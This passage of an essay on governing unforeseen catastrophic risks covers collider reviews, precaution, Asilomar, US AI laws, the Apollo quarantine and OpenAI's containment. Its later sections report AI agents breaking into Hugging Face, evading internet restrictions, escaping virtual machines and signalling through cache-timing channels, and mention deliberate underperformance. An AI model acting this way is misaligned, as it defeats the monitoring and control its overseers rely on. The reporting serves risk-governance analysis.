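So he suggests that judges examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. He lists four possible weaknesses: the theory may be defective, the scientific work may contain mistakes, the scientists may have been credulous or neglectful, and bias or outside influence may have affected them. Judges can investigate most of this without doing any physics. In the case of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), for example, a judge could have learned that the laboratory's own director chose the reviewers, and that they later withdrew some of their reassurances.

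The weakness of this method is that a review can be badly run even when the machine is safe. RHIC's reviewers made mistakes, but their conclusion about the physics has held up. A judge who found serious faults in a review would therefore have a better case for ordering a new one than for banning the experiment.

### A review board and a limit set in advance

Judges act only after someone sues, which may be too late. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Posner proposed that a federal board should review dangerous scientific projects before they begin and forbid any that pose an undue risk to human survival. He wanted such decisions to rest on costs and benefits. For illustration, he valued the loss of all human life at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. An annual risk of one in 10 million would then cost

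$$10^{-7}\times\$600\ \text{trillion}=\$60\ \text{million per year}$$

An experiment with that risk would need to produce at least $60 million a year in benefits beyond its ordinary costs.

Kent wanted people to agree on the highest acceptable risk before anyone calculated the risk of a particular experiment. RHIC's reviewers calculated their limits on the risk first, then called some of them comfortable. Setting a standard beforehand would have made it harder to call whatever figure emerged reassuring. Kent's comparison with radiation policy suggested a standard of about $10^{-15}$ per year.

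He also thought that people with no stake in an experiment should help assess it. Such people are hard to find in particle physics, because those who best understand a collider usually want to use it. A board could hire physicists from neighbouring fields and pay them to look for flaws, like the red team that Ord and colleagues recommend.

Posner and Kent both need a probability, or at least an upper limit on one, and nobody can calculate either for a danger that nobody has described. A board could only insist on a proper search for such dangers, or limit how large and irreversible the first experiments were.

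### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under this version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a government should require or how much it should spend.

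Strong versions of the precautionary principle require precautions whenever an activity might cause harm, and require the activity's supporters to prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, came close to this. Under such a rule, the burden of proof about the LHC's safety would have fallen on CERN rather than on Wagner.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option. If a regulator delays a new drug, people may die of the disease it would have treated, and if a government bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others, such as the loss of benefits they have never had.

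He kept a narrower version for catastrophes, which applies when regulators can describe what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. They should lean towards the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, unless that would cost too much or create grave dangers of its own. The proposed ban on mirror organisms fits this rule well, because the worst outcome of creating them is extreme and most experts expect little benefit.

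This catastrophic-harm principle avoids much of the paralysis, since few options could end in catastrophe. But it still requires the regulator to list the possible outcomes. If nobody has thought of the worst one, the regulator will compare the wrong outcomes and may choose the more dangerous option. People can partly correct for this by treating some features of a technology, such as the ability to copy itself, as a reason for caution even when they cannot describe the harm.

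### When biologists stopped their own work

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard of the plan from one of Berg's students and phoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment. As it became easier to combine DNA from different species, more biologists began to worry about what the resulting organisms might do.

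In mid-1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments until they could discuss the risks together. As Bostrom and colleagues note, the moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on how the work could resume. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment had to be, with measures such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Some experiments remained off limits.

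The American government's main funder of medical research turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and temporarily halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT. Researchers tested one of the fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria. The bacteria were much less likely to infect mice than the virus was. The funder began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

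Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research, so some scientists later thought the alarm had been unnecessary. They may be right about the biology, but in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that made the work look safe. The pause lasted only months. It would have set research back much more if the restrictions had stayed in place after the evidence changed.

Asilomar was clearly flawed by Kent's standard, because most of the people who set the rules wanted to do the research. The meeting also did not cover deliberate misuse. Its success probably depended on favourable conditions. Few scientists could do these experiments, most of them knew each other, and many relied on the same funder. By contrast, a company that pauses its AI research may lose customers to a rival that does not.

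### Do AI laws cover dangers that nobody has named?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main duties for certain developers are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents.

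A California law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the threshold is contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the dangers the law covers: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human involvement; and a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

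The duty to assess catastrophic risks covers only foreseeable ones. "Foreseeable" includes more than what a company actually foresaw, because courts usually ask what a reasonable person in its position could have anticipated, so a developer could not escape the duty simply by failing to think about a danger. But the definition excludes dangers that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, as well as foreseeable ones that are not on its list.

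The duty to report incidents goes a little further, because it includes cases in which a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, whether or not anyone could have predicted how it would happen. State officials might therefore learn of an unforeseen danger from the first accident it causes, which is useful if that accident is small.

An earlier, narrower version of New York's RAISE Act covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which would have excluded many foreseeable but improbable disasters. The governor signed the act after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' November 2026 report *New York RAISE Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. California allows 15 days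 for incident reports.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor who only checks that a company has followed its own framework will miss any danger the framework leaves out, but might notice it if allowed to question the framework itself.

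### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are that each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

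The wording is broader than California's. The companies promise to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", and a danger nobody has named would often first appear as unintended behaviour. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are listed only as examples of what they should watch for. Specific dangers are often added to rules after they have surprised someone. The companies also promise that their models will not hack into systems in unintended ways, two months after OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face.

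But nobody can enforce the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January.

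### Amodei's five proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory tests for four named risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

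- Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that were unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to reach set safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

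Two of these could help against unknown dangers. An evaluator inside a company can notice strange behaviour that no test was designed to find. A waiting period gives such behaviour time to appear before the model is used to help build a stronger one. OpenAI's agents needed only days to organise their attack on Hugging Face, so a 60-day wait might expose something similar, but it would not expose a harm that takes years to develop, as the damage from CFCs did.

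The proposal to assess models before internal use matters for the same reason. California requires a public report only before a model's release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Liability would encourage them to look for dangers, but what counts as reasonable care again depends largely on what a company could have foreseen, and no one could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

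### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

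This is a good argument against applying the same rules to everyone. New York's law partly avoids the problem by exempting developers below its revenue threshold. But the exemption leaves a gap, because a small company could build something dangerous without knowing it. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

In September, Sacks had made a different argument, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. Amodei has partly done so by delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, but he argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies. The unilateralist's curse supports his argument, because restraint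 by cautious companies helps less as more companies become able to build a dangerous system. If only two companies could build one, as Sacks believes, an agreement between them might be enough.

Sacks also questioned whether METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is independent of Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR, which does not take money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These connections do not show that METR's findings are wrong, but Kent's demand for reviewers with no stake is hard to meet in a field this small. The government could appoint and pay the evaluators itself, but it would still have to recruit them from the same experts.

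Other critics think the plan is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports its aims but doubts that the assessments and audits would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. He adds that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised.

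Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people and requiring companies to prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. These limits could stop a system before anyone knew what harm it might do, because they would not depend on a list of dangers. Regulators would still need a reliable way to measure a model's abilities, even when the model performs badly on purpose.

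## What protects people from a danger that everyone missed?

Nobody can design a specific safeguard against a danger they have not imagined, but some general precautions protect against many dangers. People can start small, contain anything new, stay able to stop quickly, watch for unusual effects, and make sure that somebody would survive a catastrophe. Most of these precautions help only if the harm takes time to spread. NASA tried to contain possible germs from the Moon, and OpenAI has tried to contain its most capable AI models, but the barriers leaked in both cases.

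### Three layers and a formula

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide protection against human extinction into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or prevent a long-term recovery. For any one danger, the chance of extinction over a given period is

$$p=c\times g\times e$$

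Here *c* is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. For example,

$$0.1\times0.2\times0.05=0.001$$

or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves the result, so the three researchers advise asking which factor people could halve most often with the money they have. Equal reductions are not equally useful. Lowering *c* by 0.05 would halve the risk in this example, but lowering *g* by 0.05, from 0.2 to 0.15, would reduce it by only a quarter.

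The researchers favour spreading a large budget over all three layers because each layer becomes more expensive to improve once the cheap improvements have been made. Suppose halving any layer's risk factor costs $1 billion the first time and another $2 billion the second. With $3 billion, a government could halve one factor twice, cutting the risk to a quarter, or halve all three once, cutting it to an eighth. With only $1 billion, it would have to choose a single layer.

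This advice assumes that people can improve every layer at a reasonable price. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe whatever anyone did, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies rather than on keeping the damage local. The advice also assumes that work on one layer does not weaken another, though the researchers admit that travel restrictions in a pandemic, for example, could slow the search for a treatment.

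### When there is nothing left to do

If a collider triggered vacuum decay, there would be no warning and no survivors. Both *g* and *e* would be 1, so the chance of extinction would be *c*, and money spent on response or resilience would not reduce it.

People could do much more to stop a replicator that spread slowly. If its population doubled every week, finding it ten weeks earlier would mean about a thousand times fewer copies to destroy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call dangers that grow through many moderate steps "cascading" risks. They recommend detecting the damage early, keeping a response ready, and making sure that the danger cannot disable the response. For example, a plan for a power cut should also be kept on paper. A cascading danger can still become global if it goes unrecognised for long enough, as a disease with a long incubation period might.

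With an unseen risk, nobody knows beforehand which kind of danger they face, and this makes the formula harder to use. Suppose that an unknown danger is equally likely to be unstoppable, with *g* and *e* both equal to 1, or slow, with both equal to 0.1. The average of each factor is 0.55, and multiplying the two averages suggests a 30 per cent chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The correct figure is much higher:

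$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1\times1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1\times0.1)\approx0.5$$

Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because response and resilience tend to fail against the same dangers. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from dangers that can't be stopped once they start, and only prevention can reduce that risk. Few suspected dangers are as sudden as vacuum decay, so the real mix of dangers may be much more favourable than the one assumed here.

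### Precautions that need little knowledge

A small first experiment limits the damage if the harm grows with the size of the experiment. It is less useful if the harm appears only above a certain size, or if one escaped cell is enough to start an outbreak. It also helps only if people wait long enough before running a larger one to notice what went wrong.

General monitoring can detect a danger that nobody suspects, as Lovelock's measurements of CFCs did. But someone has to decide which measurements are worth taking and then get a warning to people who can act on it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point to past disasters in which warnings never reached the decision-makers.

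Refuges matter only after everything else has failed. The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed "isolated, self-sufficient, and continuously manned underground refuges". Permanent staff are especially important for an unseen risk, since people might have no time to reach a shelter. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that new refuges would add little because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. His argument is strongest for a pandemic, which would have to reach all of these groups to cause extinction. It is weaker if the land stays uninhabitable for years, because a submarine crew would run out of food.

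No refuge would protect against something that reaches every place where people could live, and a hostile AI agent might search for survivors. Refuges also don't protect the people outside. In the earlier example, halving *e* would halve the chance of extinction but leave the chance of a global catastrophe at 2 per cent.

### The Apollo quarantine

In 1960, scientists advising the American government warned that life might exist on other worlds and that samples from the Moon could contaminate the Earth. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless. The astronomer Carl Sagan agreed that the danger was extremely unlikely, but warned that lunar microbes might "multiply explosively" on Earth. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes how NASA did little about the risk until other federal agencies insisted on a quarantine in 1964.

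NASA's head of crewed flight, George Mueller, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in 100 million. A few months later he put it at one in a billion. Carter mentions no new evidence that would explain the change. Even the lower figure was not obviously negligible. If the material would have killed all of the roughly 3.4 billion people then alive, a one-in-a-billion chance amounted to 3.4 expected deaths by Kent's measure.

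The planned laboratory in Houston grew from a room of about 9 square metres to a building of about 8,000. Biologists wanted to keep lunar organisms in, while geologists wanted to keep earthly contamination out and get the rocks quickly. They even disagreed about whether air should flow out of the laboratory, to protect the rocks, or into it, to protect the Earth, and the biologists won.

After landing in the Pacific, the astronauts were to put on sealed suits, fly by helicopter to an aircraft carrier and enter a converted travel trailer, which would take them to Houston. They would stay isolated until 21 days after their first contact with lunar dust, while technicians exposed animals and plants to the samples. Nobody knew what a lunar organism would be like, but the plan depended on any harm appearing within about three weeks, and in the species the technicians had chosen.

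In December 1968 an inspection found 140 deficiencies in the laboratory. During a full rehearsal the following March, every section had at least one break in containment. The inspection's leader, John Hodge, suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, which makes people ill but rarely kills them. NASA objected, and the committee overseeing the quarantine advised against using dangerous microbes, so nobody tested the laboratory with a live organism that could cause disease. Nobody inspected it again to confirm that NASA had made the changes the committee wanted.

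The biggest gap in the quarantine came after the capsule landed in the Pacific, when it had to let in fresh air and the crew had to open the hatch to get out. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist on the committee, argued that this made the rest of the quarantine pointless. The recovery team replied that filters on the vents would make the capsule dangerously hot and stuffy within about 12 minutes, and that lifting it onto the ship with the crew inside might kill them. The committee gave way. The rules also let doctors move a seriously ill astronaut to a hospital, which would have broken the quarantine when it mattered most.

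When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, the astronauts' suits had seawater inside, which suggests that they leaked. Carter reports two breaks in containment at the laboratory, which sent six workers into quarantine. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck: NASA's Apollo 11 moon quarantine broke down* reports that research by the historian Dagomar Degroot showed that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and that the sealed cabinets leaked. No test found a harmful organism, and NASA dropped the quarantine for crews after Apollo 14.

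Carter thinks the laboratory worked well, but says it is debatable whether it could have contained a deadly organism. The flight director Christopher Kraft dismissed the whole programme as "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". Degroot writes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*). In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (2023), he concludes that the most likely kinds of lunar microbe would probably have infected the astronauts, escaped into the ocean and got out of the laboratory.

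Degroot's main point does not depend on what the hypothetical microbes would have done, which nobody can check. The capsule was open to the sea, and the laboratory had failed its rehearsals. Many of the scientists expected the quarantine only to slow an escape. The delay could still have helped if doctors had used it to develop a treatment, but nobody could prepare one for an organism that might not exist.

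### Samples from Mars

Scientists think life is more plausible on Mars than on the Moon, and they have studied the Apollo quarantine while planning for Martian rocks. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) includes a history of the Houston laboratory. Carter advises planners to start early, since Mueller admitted that NASA should have recognised the need for a laboratory three years sooner.

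The designers of a laboratory for Martian rocks also face the old conflict over air pressure. National Geographic explains that NASA keeps its existing space samples in rooms where clean air always flows outwards, but this laboratory must also stop microbes from getting out. Its designers plan "containment inside of containment" and have looked to high-security disease laboratories for ideas.

Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that in June 2026 a biologist who studies invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist proposed building the first quarantine laboratory on the Moon. Scientists would examine samples there before sending any to Earth, and EarthSky describes the distance as an extra layer of protection. A torn glove would matter less on the Moon than in Houston. But if people worked there, someone would eventually have to decide whether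 to bring a sick colleague home, and in 1969 NASA put its crew's safety first. Robots would avoid this problem, though they might not be able to do every test.

### Pausing and containing AI models

OpenAI announced new safeguards in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring software was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were to pause the work immediately.

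A month later, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring software detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October.

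Since then OpenAI has trained these models without live internet access. They practise browsing on a stored copy of the web, which the company calls an "offline world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

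OpenAI tested the new barriers by telling teams of its strongest models to break through them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. Some escaped from virtual machines, the software that isolates a program from the computer it runs on. Others sent messages between isolated machines by altering data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI has fixed many of the flaws.

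These tests are better evidence than NASA had, because OpenAI tested its barriers with the kind of models they are meant to contain. But the results apply only to the models tested, and OpenAI accepts that stronger ones may find weaknesses it does not know about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company repeats the tests continuously and no longer relies on isolation alone.

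In November it introduced Control Room, a system for stopping a model quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission to continue. Once someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

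Control Room can stop a model without anyone understanding what has gone wrong, so it is useful against an unseen risk. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. In September the software had already raised the alarm, and much of the delay seems to have come from confusion about what to do. A faster switch helps then only if staff are also quicker to use it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system and how many of those stops were false alarms.

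Stopping a model also cannot undo what it has already done. Control Room cuts off the model's output, but other parts of the research job may keep running. Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research systems, so it could not stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers.
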